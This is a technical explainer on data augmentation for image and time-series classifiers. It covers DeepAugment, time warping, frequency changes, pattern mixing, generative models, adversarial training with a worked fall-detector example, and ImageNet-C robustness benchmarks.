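DeepAugment distorts pictures with a damaged neural network. Hendrycks, Basart and colleagues (2020), in *The Many Faces of Robustness*, took two networks that output images, one built for compression and one for sharpening low-resolution pictures. They randomly zeroed, negated or transposed some of the weights and internal signals, then passed every training photograph through the networks. The outputs show the same objects with strange colours and textures. The pseudocode in *Towards Robustness of Neural Networks* (2021) gives each image a 5% chance of triggering new damage to the weights, so about 20 consecutive photographs share the same damage.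 The method assumes that a damaged network changes the texture but leaves the object recognisable, and nobody specifies in advance exactly what it will change.

### Changing the values and timing of a series

Many transformations for time series are adapted from ones for images. The table below gives the settings that Iwana and Uchida (2020) used in *An empirical survey of data augmentation for time series classification* for a series $x_1,\dots,x_T$ with values rescaled to between −1 and 1.

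| Transformation | Augmented series | Typical setting | Assumption about the class |
|---|---|---|---|
| Jittering | $x_t + \epsilon_t$ | $\epsilon_t \sim \mathcal N(0,\,0.03^2)$ | Slight noise doesn't affect it |
| Scaling | $\alpha x_t$ | $\alpha \sim \mathcal N(1,\,0.2^2)$ | Overall strength doesn't affect it |
| Magnitude warping | $\alpha_t x_t$, where $\alpha_t$ follows a smooth curve | Curve through four random points drawn from $\mathcal N(1,\,0.2^2)$ | Gradual changes in strength don't affect it |
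| Permutation | Equal segments in a new order | Two to five segments | The order of the segments doesn't affect it |
| Slicing | $W$ consecutive values, stretched back to length $T$ | $W = 0.9\,T$ | Any 90% of the series is enough to show it |
| Time warping | $x_{\tau(t)}$, where $\tau$ is a smooth distortion of time | Four random points, as in magnitude warping | Gradual changes in speed don't affect it |
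| Window warping | One short stretch at half or double speed | 10% of the series | The speed of a short stretch doesn't affect it |

A common way to construct the time distortion $\tau$ is to treat the random curve as a playback speed. The software adds up the speeds from the start to get $\tau(t)$, the moment of the source to show at step $t$, and rescales the result so that the copy ends where the source ends. Where $\tau(t)$ falls between two measurements, the software interpolates.

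One channel of the belt sensor has 200 measurements per window. Slicing keeps 180 consecutive measurements and stretches them back to 200. If somebody hits the ground in the last 20 measurements, the slice may leave out the impact but keep the label "fall". Window warping stretches 20 of the measurements to 40 or compresses them to 10, so the software has to resample the resulting 220 or 190 measurements to 200.

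Um and colleagues chose some of these transformations to imitate particular kinds of variation. Rotation imitated differences in how patients wore the sensor. Permutation and time warping imitated variation in where an event falls within a window, since the window's start is arbitrary. A series with only one channel can't be rotated, so "rotation" there usually means flipping the sign, which turns every peak into a trough.

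### Two transformations of a fall

Suppose eight successive measurements of total acceleration during a fall are, in g:

$$1.0,\quad 1.0,\quad 0.7,\quad 0.3,\quad 3.2,\quad 1.6,\quad 1.0,\quad 1.0$$

The body drops at the third and fourth values and hits the ground at the fifth. For magnitude warping, let the smooth curve be 0.9, 1.0, 1.1, 1.2, 1.1, 1.0, 0.9, 0.8. Multiplying gives

$$0.90,\quad 1.00,\quad 0.77,\quad 0.36,\quad 3.52,\quad 1.60,\quad 0.90,\quad 0.80$$

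This still looks like a fall, with a slightly harder impact. But the last value, 0.8 g, is odd, because a working sensor should measure 1 g when a person is lying still.

For permutation, cut the original into four pairs and swap the middle two:

$$1.0,\quad 1.0,\quad 3.2,\quad 1.6,\quad 0.7,\quad 0.3,\quad 1.0,\quad 1.0$$

Now the impact comes before the drop. The peak, the average and the set of values are unchanged, so a classifier that relied only on a high peak would be unaffected, but one that had learned that falls begin with a drop would have to unlearn it.

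Developers often reuse the same settings across very different signals. For example, *LEAVES* (Yu, Yang and Sano, 2022) used the same limits for heart recordings, brain recordings and body movement. It capped the strength of noise, scaling and magnitude warping at 0.05, and the number of permuted segments at five.

Skaf, Kern and colleagues (2026), in *Rapid Augmentations for Time Series (RATS)*, offer a software library with 17 methods that developers can chain together, each applied with its own probability. If a chain has three methods, each with a probability of one half, an eighth of the series pass through unchanged. Skaf and colleagues note that there is no standard measure of quality for augmented series. They compared some copies with their sources using dynamic time warping (DTW), a distance that lets one series stretch or compress in time to match another. A reversed series scored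 93.5% similarity. But reversing a recording of a fall puts the impact before the drop, so a high score doesn't guarantee that the label is valid.

### Changing the frequencies

A discrete Fourier transform rewrites a series as a sum of waves:

$$X_k = \sum_{t=1}^{T} x_t\,e^{-2\pi i k t/T} = A_k\,e^{i\varphi_k}.$$

The amplitude $A_k$ is the strength of the $k$-th wave, and the phase $\varphi_k$ determines where its crests fall. A four-second window has waves at 0.25, 0.5, 0.75 cycles per second and so on. The software changes some amplitudes or phases and transforms the result back into a series.

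The library by Skaf and colleagues includes two such methods. One adds separate Gaussian noise to every amplitude and phase. The other removes a random band of neighbouring frequencies, which assumes that no single band is essential to the class. In a window of walking data, removing the band around two cycles per second could delete most of the step rhythm.

Every wave runs through the whole series, so changing one affects the whole series. *FreRA* (2025) counts this as an advantage for classification because a frequency component captures a global feature of the series. That advantage is plausible for a steady rhythm but less so for a fall, which lasts a fraction of the window.

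Researchers make opposite assumptions about whether the class depends on the amplitudes or the phases. In image work, *FOUND* (2025) assumes that phases hold the shapes and amplitudes hold style, texture and lighting. It blends the amplitudes of one picture with those of another and keeps the phases of the first:

$$A'_k = (1-\lambda)A_k(x) + \lambda A_k(x_{\text{style}}), \qquad \varphi'_k = \varphi_k(x).$$

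*Integrating Frequency Guidance into Multi-source Domain Generalization for Bearing Fault Diagnosis* (2025) applies this view to the vibrations of machine bearings. But for EEG, which records the brain's electrical activity, a popular method keeps the amplitudes and randomises the phases. *Is Limited Participant Diversity Impeding EEG-based Machine Learning?* (2025) reports that this method improved results the most in an earlier comparison of EEG augmentations. It also warns that the method destroys the shape of the waves, which doctors use to recognise epilepsy and some stages of sleep.

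Random phases would be a bad choice for the fall detector. In a window of 200 measurements that is flat apart from a single spike of 3 g, the spike consists of waves of all frequencies whose crests coincide at one moment. Random phases spread the same energy over the whole window, which turns the spike into fluctuations of about $3/\sqrt{200} \approx 0.2$ g. Each wave keeps its amplitude, but the window no longer contains anything that resembles an impact.

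A safer frequency change, used in speech recognition, is to stretch or compress the frequency scale. This imitates a speaker with a longer or shorter vocal tract without changing the word.

### Mixing series of the same class

Pattern mixing makes a new series from two or more recorded ones, usually of the same class, and gives it their common label. Interpolation is the simplest version. The method SMOTE, which developers use to enlarge rare classes, takes a series $x$ and one of its nearest neighbours $x_{\text{NN}}$ in the same class and picks a random point between them:

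$$x' = x + \lambda\,(x_{\text{NN}} - x), \qquad 0 \le \lambda \le 1.$$

This works badly if the same event happens at different times. Suppose two falls both peak at 3.2 g, one at the fifth measurement and the other at the eighth, and each is at 1 g when the other peaks. Their average has two peaks of 2.1 g, which looks like two stumbles.

Barycentric averaging avoids this by aligning the series with DTW first. It starts with a provisional average, matches every series to it, replaces each point of the average with the mean of the values matched to it, and repeats. Equal weights would give only one average per class, so the weighted version varies them. In one scheme, the software picks a series at random and gives large weights to two of its five nearest neighbours and small weights to the rest. The results can be so close to the recorded series that they add little.

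Guided warping takes the values from one series and the timing from another. Iwana and Uchida (2020), in *Time Series Data Augmentation for Neural Networks by Time Warping*, call the first series the student and the second the teacher. Dynamic time warping matches each moment of the teacher to a moment of the student, and the new series has the student's values at the teacher's times. If the student peaks at 3.2 g early in the window and the teacher peaks at 2.5 g late in the window, the new series peaks at 3.2 g late in the window. Thirty recorded falls give 900 student-teacher pairs, including each fall paired with itself.

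The teacher can be a random series or the one in a small batch whose average distance to other classes most exceeds its average distance to its own class. Iwana and Uchida also tried matching short stretches instead of single points, because point-by-point matching sometimes produces abrupt jumps.

The advantage of guided warping over random warping is that both the values and the timing come from real recordings of the class. Guided warping assumes that timing can be swapped between members of a class, while averaging assumes that anything between two members is also a member. Either assumption can fail if the class is varied. For example, if "fall" includes both a quick trip and a slow slide from a chair, an average of the two may resemble neither.

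Pattern mixing is also much slower than random transformation. In Iwana and Uchida's survey, each random transformation took at most 0.12 seconds on average to double a dataset, while guided warping with a random teacher took about 70 seconds and weighted averaging took 2,300 seconds.

A related approach splits each series into a trend, a repeating cycle and a remainder, shuffles blocks of the remainder, and adds the parts back together. It assumes that the class doesn't depend on the order of events in the remainder.

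### Generated examples

A generative model learns the distribution of the training examples and draws new ones from it. *Data Augmentation for Time-Series Classification* (Gao, Liu and Li, 2023), a survey of more than 60 techniques, lists many generative adversarial networks (GANs). A GAN consists of a generator, which turns random numbers into a series, and a discriminator, which estimates whether a series is real. Training sets the two against each other until the discriminator can hardly tell generated series from real ones. "Adversarial" refers to this competition, not to attacks on the classifier. In a conditional GAN, both networks also receive extra information, such as the class. One system in the survey generated readings like those that wearable sensors would record during moments of stress.

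GANs are still used for time series. Lin, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Preserving Temporal Dynamics in Time Series Generation*, study models that generate a series step by step for forecasting. Each step builds on earlier generated values, so a small early error can grow. They correct this with a procedure that brings the changes between neighbouring time points back in line with those in real data.

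Newer generators are mostly diffusion models. Training adds noise to a real example $x_0$ in many small steps. After step $s$ the example has become

$$x_s = \sqrt{a_s}\,x_0 + \sqrt{1-a_s}\,\varepsilon,$$

where $\varepsilon$ is Gaussian noise and $a_s$ falls from nearly 1 to nearly 0. A network $\varepsilon_\theta$ learns to estimate the noise from the noisy example, the step and the class $y$, by minimising

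$$\mathbb E\,\big\lVert \varepsilon - \varepsilon_\theta(x_s, s, y)\big\rVert^2 .$$

A diffusion model generates an example by starting with pure noise and removing a little of the estimated noise at each step. *A Time-Series Data Augmentation Model through Diffusion and Transformer Integration* (2025) combines a diffusion model with a transformer, the type of network behind most language models, to augment time series.

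A new example can take its label from a source example or from the class the developer requests. If the developer requests a class and the model starts from pure noise, there is no source example to compare the result with, and the label is only as reliable as the generator. Using that label assumes that the generator has learned what separates the classes, which is doubtful if it was trained on only a few dozen staged falls.

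Alternatively, the software adds noise to a real example, stops partway, and the model then removes the noise. The result keeps the label of the source example. If $a_s$ is 0.9 when the noise stops, most of the source survives and the copy differs in detail. If $a_s$ is 0.1, the model must generate most of the series, and the result may belong to another class. This version assumes that whatever defines the class survives the noise. Autoencoders, which compress an example into a short code and reconstruct it, can be used in a similar way. The software changes the code slightly before reconstruction and keeps the label.

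A generator also learns the patterns in its training data. It can fill gaps between the recorded falls, but like reweighting, it doesn't make up for sensor orientations that no volunteer recorded, however realistic its output is.

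## How does adversarial augmentation choose its examples?

Adversarial augmentation uses the current classifier to choose how to alter each source example. A search procedure looks through the perturbation set for a copy with a high loss, and the classifier then trains on that copy. Mądry, Makelov and colleagues (2017), in *Towards Deep Learning Models Resistant to Adversarial Attacks*, write the goal as a min-max problem. If $S(x_i)$ is the perturbation set of the source example $x_i$, training on $n$ examples should solve

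$$\min_\theta\; \frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n}\; \max_{x'\in S(x_i)} \ell\big(f_\theta(x'),\, y_i\big).$$

The min-max loss is the augmented loss with a maximum in place of the average over random settings. If the maximum is small for some example, the classifier has low loss on every copy in that example's perturbation set, however often each copy turns up in use. The coverage bound included the factor $B$ because a shift might concentrate on the copies with the highest loss. The min-max loss counts only those copies, so it doesn't need $B$ for a shift that moves inputs within their perturbation sets. But this holds only for the training examples, and only if the search finds the maximum.

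### One gradient-sign step by hand

Suppose a very simple fall detector uses two numbers from each window: the highest total acceleration $x_1$ and the lowest $x_2$, both in g. It computes the score

$$a(x) = 2x_1 - 4x_2 - 3.6$$

and converts it into a probability of a fall, $p = 1/(1+e^{-a})$. A recorded fall with a peak of 3.2 g and a low of 0.5 g has a score of 0.8, so $p$ is 0.69 and the loss, $-\ln p$, is 0.37.

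The gradient of the loss with respect to the input is $-(1-p)$ times the weights $(2, -4)$, which gives $(-0.62,\ 1.24)$. So the loss rises if the peak gets lower or the low gets higher. The gradient-sign step, which Mądry and colleagues credit to Goodfellow, Shlens and Szegedy, keeps only the signs of the gradient and moves every input by the full radius $\varepsilon$:

$$x' = x + \varepsilon\,\mathrm{sign}\big(\nabla_x \ell(f_\theta(x), y)\big).$$

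With a radius of 0.2 g, the copy is $(3.0,\ 0.7)$. Its score is −0.4, so the probability of a fall drops to 0.40 and the detector now misses the fall. The loss rises to 0.91.

Random changes of the same size rarely make the score negative. If both inputs change independently by random amounts between −0.2 and 0.2 g, only one copy in 16 gets a negative score. The gradient-sign step finds the lowest-scoring copy at once because the score is linear. Each input contributes separately, so the score is lowest when each one moves as far as the radius allows in the direction that reduces it. The score then falls by $\varepsilon(|2|+|-4|) = 1.2$.

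### Projected gradient descent and adversarial training

In a neural network the gradient changes from point to point, so a single large step can miss the worst copies. Projected gradient descent takes many small steps and recomputes the gradient after each one:

$$x^{(t+1)} = \Pi_{S(x)}\Big(x^{(t)} + \alpha\,\mathrm{sign}\big(\nabla_x \ell(f_\theta(x^{(t)}), y)\big)\Big).$$

Here $\alpha$ is the step size, and the projection $\Pi$ returns the copy to the nearest point of the perturbation set if a step has left it. With the maximum norm, projecting just means clipping. If a measurement was 1.0 g in the source and the radius is 0.2 g, a step to 1.23 g becomes 1.2 g. (The procedure climbs the loss, but it descends the negative loss, hence the name.)

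Adversarial training repeats the following loop:

1. Take a small batch of source examples and move each to a random point in its perturbation set.
2. Run projected gradient descent on each one without changing the classifier.
3. Update the classifier's parameters to lower the loss on the resulting copies, using the labels of their sources.

Mądry and colleagues used seven steps of size 2 and a radius of 8 for the small photographs of CIFAR-10, whose pixel values run from 0 to 255. For the handwritten digits of MNIST, whose pixel values run from 0 to 1, they used 40 steps of size 0.01 and a radius of 0.3.

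This search is not guaranteed to find the true maximum. To test it, Mądry and colleagues restarted it from 100,000 random points around each of several examples. The searches ended at many different copies, but their losses were very similar, with no extreme outliers. They concluded that other gradient-based methods are unlikely to find copies with much higher loss, though isolated ones could exist.

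Training against only one gradient-sign step worked badly at large radii, because the network learned to handle only the narrow range of copies that this step produces and still had no defence against the multi-step search. When trained against the multi-step search, some small networks assigned every input to the same class, although they could learn to classify undisturbed inputs.

A large network adversarially trained on CIFAR-10 reached 45.8% accuracy against a 20-step search for adversarial examples. Its accuracy on unaltered images was 87.3%, compared with 95.2% after ordinary training. On MNIST, a single gradient-sign step reduced the accuracy of an ordinarily trained network from 99.2% to 6.4%. The adversarially trained network had 89.3% accuracy under the strongest attack tested and 98.8% on unaltered images.

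*ODE guided Neural Data Augmentation Techniques for Time Series Data* (Sarkar, Raj and Iyengar, 2019) applies a related idea to time series. One of its methods takes the direction of each change from the sign of the classifier's gradient and the size from how fast the series is changing at that moment, capped at 0.33 on series that span about 6 units. Flat stretches therefore stay nearly flat. On the gesture dataset CricketX, an iterated gradient-sign attack cut accuracy from 79.0% to 20.8%. After training with the altered copies, accuracy was 79.5% without the attack and 72.1% with it. Choosing the signs at random gave lower accuracy than taking them from the gradient, so the direction of the changes mattered as well as their size.

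### Adversarial data augmentation for unseen domains

A small radius around each input suits a defence against attacks, but many shifts are larger. Volpi, Namkoong and colleagues (2018), in *Generalizing to Unseen Domains via Adversarial Data Augmentation*, wanted a classifier trained on one kind of data to work on others that nobody had sampled. They start from distributionally robust optimisation, which minimises the loss under the worst distribution near the training distribution $P_0$:

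$$\min_\theta\; \sup_{P:\,D(P,P_0)\le\rho} \mathbb{E}_P\big[\ell(f_\theta(x), y)\big].$$

The distance $D$ is a Wasserstein distance, the smallest average cost of moving probability to turn $P_0$ into $P$. The budget $\rho$ therefore limits the average movement, so one example may move a long way if others stay where they are. A fixed radius would apply the same limit to every example.

Volpi and colleagues measure the movement in feature space. The features $g_\theta(x)$ are the outputs of the network's last hidden layer, from which the final layer computes the class scores. Colouring a grey digit changes nearly every pixel but may change the features little, so the search can make large visible changes at low cost. Optimising over all distributions directly is intractable, so they replace the budget with a penalty of strength $\gamma$. The problem then splits into a separate search for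 each source example:

$$\phi_\gamma(x_0,y_0) = \sup_x\Big\{\ell\big(f_\theta(x),y_0\big) - \tfrac{\gamma}{2}\,\lVert g_\theta(x)-g_\theta(x_0)\rVert^2\Big\}.$$

A large $\gamma$ keeps the copy near its source. If the loss rises with slope $s$ in feature space, the move that maximises the penalised loss has length about $s/\gamma$ and raises it by about $s^2/(2\gamma)$. Minimising $\phi_\gamma$ therefore resembles adding the smoothing penalty that Bishop derived for noise, except that it flattens the loss with respect to the features instead of the output with respect to the raw input.

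The algorithm alternates between training the network and generating examples. In the digit experiments, each round trained the network for 100 updates, altered copies of examples with 15 gradient steps each, and added the copies to the dataset under their old labels. After up to four rounds, the algorithm trained the network on the full dataset. Each round measures distance from the examples it started with, which may themselves be copies from an earlier round, so a copy can drift further from any originally collected example with each round.

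The network trained on 10,000 MNIST digits with four rounds of augmentation and $\gamma = 1$ correctly classified 33.5% of digits in photographs of house numbers, compared with 28.3% after ordinary training. Accuracy rose from 54.8% to 58.4% on digits with coloured backgrounds and from 40.6% to 44.1% on computer-generated digits. On USPS, a set of scanned digits much like MNIST, accuracy fell from 78.9% to 76.8%, a difference about as large as the spread between runs. Volpi and colleagues suspect a trade-off between accuracy on distant domains and accuracy on near ones.

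The strength of the penalty made little difference. Across values of $\gamma$ from $10^{-6}$ to $10^4$, accuracy on house numbers after four rounds stayed between 30.4% and 34.6%, with no steady trend. So it is unclear how much the penalty, rather than the small number of search steps, limited how much the copies changed.

The benefit also varied with the training data. In simulated street scenes, where the task was to assign a class to every pixel, a model trained on scenes of a highway at night improved in all ten test conditions, but one trained on scenes of a city in spring got worse in nine of the ten.

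### Looking for uncertain examples

Zhao, Liu and colleagues (2020), in *Maximum-Entropy Adversarial Data Augmentation for Improved Generalization and Robustness*, argue that the loss alone doesn't push copies far enough from the source. They add the entropy of the classifier's output, which measures its uncertainty:

$$h(x) = -\sum_j p_j(x)\ln p_j(x).$$

The search now maximises $\ell + \beta h$ minus the distance penalty, where $h$ is the entropy of the classifier's predicted class probabilities. The entropy is zero when the classifier gives one class all the probability and highest when it gives every class the same. Zhao and colleagues include the entropy because it is a lower bound on how much information the features retain about the input, and they expect inputs that the network can't compress well to resemble large shifts.

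Suppose a two-class classifier is nearly certain of the correct class, and let $\beta$ be 10, the value in the digit experiments. Without the distance penalty, $\ell + 10h$ rises as the probability of the correct class falls to about 0.44, then declines for a while as the probability falls further. With the extra term, a search by small steps would therefore stop just past the classifier's decision boundary, while a search that maximised the loss alone would keep going.

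The entropy term raised accuracy on house numbers to 42.0%, from 35.7% for the method of Volpi and colleagues in the same experiment. On CIFAR-10-C, a version of the CIFAR-10 test set with 15 kinds of corruption, accuracy averaged over four network types was 80.5% with the entropy term and 75.1% for the method of Volpi and colleagues. Ordinary training reached 71.0%, adversarial training 72.8%, and mixup, which blends examples at random, 76.5%. Adversarial selection without the entropy term was therefore slightly worse on average than mixup.

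### Searching over the settings of a transformation

The methods so far let the search change each pixel or measurement separately. The search can instead choose the settings of a transformation, so that the copies differ from the originals only in ways the transformation can produce.

AugMax does this with AugMix. Wang, Xiao and colleagues (2021), in *AugMax*, still draw the operations at random, but use gradient steps to choose the four mixing numbers, $m$ and $w_1, w_2, w_3$, that give the highest loss. Training then combines the loss on the original, the loss on the mixture and a penalty for treating them differently. Wang and colleagues also compared several ways of dividing the settings between chance and the search, using CIFAR-100 and its corrupted version:

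| What the search chooses | Clean accuracy | Accuracy under corruption |
|---|---|---|
| No search, only crops and flips | 77.99% | 48.46% |
| Nothing (AugMix) | 78.23% | 62.67% |
| Mixing weights (AugMax) | 78.52% | 64.02% |
| Settings such as rotation angles | 72.36% | 56.89% |
| Settings and mixing weights | 56.61% | 38.65% |
| Individual pixels (adversarial training) | 60.94% | 47.71% |

The classifier did worse when the search chose both the settings and the weights than when there was no search. Wang and colleagues attribute this to a lack of variety. Copies that no longer showed their labelled class could also have caused it, and the result is consistent with both explanations.

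AugMax also adds a new normalisation layer, which accounts for part of its advantage over AugMix. On CIFAR-10-C, one network reached 89.01% accuracy with AugMix alone, 89.74% with AugMix and the new layer, and 90.67% with AugMax and the new layer. On the corrupted ImageNet photographs, AugMax and the new layer together gained only 0.43 points over AugMix.

Calian, Stimberg and colleagues (2021), in *Defending Against Image Corruptions Through Adversarial Augmentations*, turn DeepAugment into a search in a similar way. Instead of damaging an image-to-image network at random, their method, AdversarialAugment, uses projected gradient steps to find a change $\delta$ to the network's weights $\phi$ that makes the output image hard to classify:

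$$\max_{\delta}\; \ell\big(f_\theta(c_{\phi+\delta}(x)),\, y\big) \quad\text{subject to}\quad \frac{\lVert\delta_i\rVert}{\lVert\phi_i\rVert}\le\nu \ \text{ for every layer } i,$$

where $c_\phi$ is the image-to-image network. Without the limit, the search could set $\delta = -\phi$, which can wipe the image out completely. Calian and colleagues chose $\nu = 0.015$ for CIFAR-10, so each layer's weights may change by at most 1.5% in overall size. They also scale the change back if a measure of structural similarity between the copy and the original falls too low.

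On CIFAR-10-C, the search with a sharpening network cut the average error from 29.37% to 15.47%. But AugMix alone reduced it to 12.26% and DeepAugment alone to 11.94%. Adding the search to the two combined reduced the error only from 7.99% to 7.83%. It helped more on ImageNet, where four image-to-image networks lowered a relative error score from 70.05 to 62.90. Results also depended on the choice of network. With a compression network, accuracy on undisturbed CIFAR-10 photographs fell from 91.17% to 75.18%, probably because that network severely blurs such small images even when its weights hardly change.

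For time series, the code inside an autoencoder offers a similar set of controls. Kim, Choi and Choo (2021), in *Augmenting Imbalanced Time-series Data via Adversarial Perturbation in Latent Space*, trained a small second network to alter that code so that the decoded series raised the prediction error. The task was to forecast air pollution, so the labels were numbers instead of classes. When the changes were a tenth of each code value's usual spread, the squared error on test data was 0.334, compared with 0.353 for random changes of the same size. At three tenths, the error rose to 0.444 with adversarial changes but only to 0.355 with random ones.

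### TADA: searching over timing

A search that adds something to each measurement mostly changes the height of a series. To imitate a delayed event, it has to flatten the original peak and build a new one later, which takes a large radius. In *TADA*, Lee, Kwon and Jo (2024) designed temporal adversarial data augmentation to change timing directly. It follows the alternating algorithm of Volpi and colleagues, but the search adjusts a time warp instead of the measurements.

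Ordinary time warping gives the search no useful gradient because it picks measurements by index. Suppose the third value of the copy is the fifth measurement of the source. Changing the index from 5 to 5.01 still picks the fifth measurement, so the loss stays the same and the gradient is zero. At some larger index, the choice jumps to the sixth measurement, and the gradient doesn't exist at that point. Interpolating between neighbouring measurements could solve this, but Lee and colleagues use the Fourier transform instead.

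Shifting a segment of $N$ measurements in time by $\delta$ changes the phase of each wave in it but leaves the amplitudes alone:

$$X'_k = X_k\,e^{2\pi i k\delta/N}.$$

In a segment of 20 measurements, a shift of 2.5 measurements moves the slowest wave by an eighth of its cycle, the next by a quarter of its cycle, and so on. The right-hand side varies smoothly with $\delta$, even between whole numbers, so the search can calculate how a slightly longer delay would affect the loss.

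A single shift moves everything in a segment by the same amount, but a warp needs a different shift at each moment. TADA therefore cuts the series into overlapping segments, one centred on each measurement. It transforms each segment, shifts its phases by an amount specific to that segment, transforms it back, and keeps only the central value. These central values form the warped series $x_{1+\delta_1},\dots,x_{T+\delta_T}$.

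The shifts can't be arbitrary, or the copy might run backwards. TADA converts the numbers that the search adjusts into a valid warp in three stages. Take five raw numbers, 2, 5, 3, 2 and 4:

1. Subtract the smallest and add up the results from the left, which gives 0, 3, 4, 4, 6. This sequence never decreases, so time never runs backwards.
2. Rescale it to the length of the series, 0 to 4, which gives 0, 2, 2.67, 2.67, 4. The copy now starts and ends with the source. Subtracting the positions 0, 1, 2, 3, 4 leaves the shifts 0, 1, 0.67, −0.33, 0.
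3. If a shift exceeds the maximum, shrink them all in proportion. With a maximum of half a measurement, they become 0, 0.5, 0.33, −0.17, 0.

The copy then takes its values from the source at times 0, 1.5, 2.33, 2.83 and 4. The maximum shift must be shorter than a segment, because the Fourier transform treats each segment as a repeating pattern and a longer shift would bring in values from the wrong end.

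Lee and colleagues tested TADA on heart recordings (ECG) from five collections, brain recordings (EEG) from three medical centres, and human activity data from five devices. They trained on one collection, centre or device and tested on the others. The table shows F1 scores, averaged over classes and choices of training data. "TADA+" combines the search over timing with the search over amplitude.

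| Training method | ECG | EEG | Activity |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary training | 46.25 | 61.15 | 54.17 |
| Mixup | 46.97 | 60.82 | 53.19 |
| Amplitude search (Volpi and colleagues) | 45.54 | 61.54 | 55.68 |
| Timing search (TADA) | 46.25 | 61.14 | 53.23 |
| Both (TADA+) | 47.08 | 62.14 | 56.19 |

TADA alone did no better than ordinary training on ECG, EEG or activity data. The combination had the highest average on all three, but it beat mixup on ECG by only 0.11 points, and the results have no error bars. Its gain on activity data came mainly from models trained on one device, whose score rose from 34.41 to 50.27. Scores fell for models trained on three of the other four devices. Adding meta-learning to TADA+ raised the EEG score to 67.35 but lowered the activity score to 52.68. These results suggest that changes in timing and amplitude complement each other, but they don't establish how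 large the benefit is.

### Why the search favours invalid labels

Adversarial augmentation searches for altered copies that maximise the loss under the source window's label. Suppose a good classifier gives each window's true class a probability of 99%. An altered fall that is still a fall has a loss of $-\ln 0.99 = 0.01$. If the alteration has turned the fall into a real sit-down, the classifier gives "fall" a probability of only about 1%, and the loss is $-\ln 0.01 = 4.6$. This high loss looks like a serious mistake by the classifier, although the classifier is right and the label is wrong.

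If 1% of the copies in a perturbation set have changed class, random augmentation produces an invalid label about once in a hundred copies. A perfect adversarial search over the same set would pick an invalid copy every time once the classifier classified all the valid ones correctly. The search therefore becomes more likely to pick invalid copies as the classifier improves.

Small radii avoid invalid labels when the classes are far apart. A change of 8 in 255 to each pixel rarely turns a photograph of a cat into one of a dog, so the search has to exploit weaknesses in the classifier. Mądry and colleagues point out that if each pixel may move by more than half the available range, the search can turn any image into a uniform grey, from which no classifier can recover the class. The belt sensor has a similar limit. If a fall and a sit-down differed only in peak height, by the 1.7 g that Ibrahim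 and Younis measured, any radius above 0.85 g would let the search turn both into the same trace.

None of the methods above checks the class of a copy. Volpi and colleagues put an infinite penalty on changing a label, which forces each copy to carry its source's label but doesn't stop the input from changing class. Their penalty on feature distance should make such changes less likely, to the extent that the features reflect the real classes. Calian and colleagues explicitly assume in their theory that the corruptions leave the true label unchanged. The structural similarity score is only a proxy for this condition, since it compares images without reference to their classes. TADA likewise limits shifts to a maximum number of measurements, which is the same for every class.

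Kim and colleagues warn that an adversarial search may keep raising the training loss indefinitely unless its transformations preserve the relevant properties. Later methods try to set better limits on the search. Some use a separate radius for each example, while time-series methods such as TSA-STAT, DTW-AR and RO-TS use other measures of similarity.

### What the search costs

Each step of projected gradient descent needs a forward and a backward pass through the network, about as much computation as an ordinary training update. Training with seven steps therefore takes roughly eight times as much computation as ordinary training, and training with 40 steps takes about 41 times as much. When Wang and colleagues timed a fairly small network on ImageNet, one pass through the data took 2,669 seconds with ordinary training and 37,162 seconds with adversarial training. On a single graphics processor,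 the 90 passes they used would take about three days with ordinary training and 39 days with adversarial training.

AugMax took 5,264 seconds per pass, about 1.5 times as long as AugMix. The search sets only four numbers instead of some 150,000 pixel values, but this alone saves little time because computing each gradient still requires backpropagation through the whole classifier. Wang and colleagues attribute the saving to an accelerated search with early stopping. *Stop Walking in Circles! Bailing Out Early in Projected Gradient Descent* (2025) applies early stopping to projected gradient descent. With a fixed step size, that search can return to an earlier copy and then repeat the same steps, so stopping at that point loses nothing.

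The algorithm of Volpi and colleagues reduces computation by searching for new examples only occasionally. It runs four rounds of 15 steps, so each copy it generates takes at most 60 steps, whereas seven-step adversarial training over 100 passes through the data takes 700 steps per source example. Some of this saving is lost if the developer doesn't know how large a shift to expect, because Volpi and colleagues then train seven models with different penalties and use whichever is most confident about a given input.

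Searching through an image-to-image network takes more computation because the gradient has to pass through that network as well as the classifier. Calian and colleagues reduced their ImageNet photographs to 128 by 128 pixels to make the search feasible. DeepAugment needs no gradients from the classifier, so a developer can generate all of its images before training starts.

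## Against which shifts has augmentation been shown to help?

Augmentation helps most against disturbances that resemble the alterations used in training, and it helps less as the disturbances become less similar to them. Training on a broad mix of alterations slows this decline. The most systematic experiments use photographs, because researchers can apply dozens of disturbances to the same pictures and still know what each picture shows.

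### From one kind of noise to another

Geirhos, Medina Temme and colleagues (2018), in *Generalisation in humans and deep neural networks*, sorted ImageNet photographs into 16 everyday classes, such as dog, car and chair. They trained a separate network on each of several distortions, including blur, low contrast and noise. On the distortion they were trained on, these networks classified images more accurately than human observers, who saw each picture for a fifth of a second.

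The networks did much worse on distortions they had not been trained on. Uniform noise adds a random amount to every pixel, while salt-and-pepper noise turns randomly chosen pixels black or white. Both look grainy to a person, but a network trained on either one performed close to chance on the other. Training on uniform noise together with a second distortion improved results on a few distortions that were in neither category. But those networks also trained for twice as long, and longer training helped by itself.

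The most demanding test used a network trained on every distortion except one kind of noise. It was accurate on all eight distortions it had trained on, but only 11 to 14% accurate on the unseen noise. A network trained on that noise was over 70% accurate on it. The coverage argument gives no guarantee for unseen distortions, and this noise was too heavy for the smoothing argument to apply.

### ImageNet-C and the first large gains

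Different groups used to test robustness on different distortions, which made their results hard to compare. Hendrycks and Dietterich (2019), in *Benchmarking Neural Network Robustness to Common Corruptions and Perturbations*, therefore built ImageNet-C, a standard test set that applies 15 corruptions to the ImageNet validation photographs at five levels of severity each. The corruptions fall into four groups: noise, blur, weather (such as fog and frost) and digital effects (such as pixelation and JPEG compression). The paper discourages training on these corruptions because the test is meant to measure how a network handles corruptions it was not trained on.

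Some corruptions are harder than others, so they divide a network's errors by those of AlexNet, an older network. If $E^f_{s,c}$ is the error rate of network $f$ on corruption $c$ at severity $s$, the corruption error is

$$\mathrm{CE}^f_c = 100\cdot\frac{\sum_{s=1}^{5}E^f_{s,c}}{\sum_{s=1}^{5}E^{\text{AlexNet}}_{s,c}}.$$

A network that misclassifies 60% of foggy photographs, where AlexNet misclassifies 80%, has a corruption error of 75 on fog. The mean corruption error, or mCE, is the average of these errors over the 15 corruptions.

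A network can lower its mCE just by becoming more accurate overall. ResNet-50, a common network for such experiments, has an mCE of 76.7, but its error on undisturbed photographs is also much lower than AlexNet's (23.9% against 43.5%). Hendrycks and Dietterich also calculated a relative mCE, which subtracts the error on undisturbed photographs. On that measure, the newer networks were no more robust than AlexNet.

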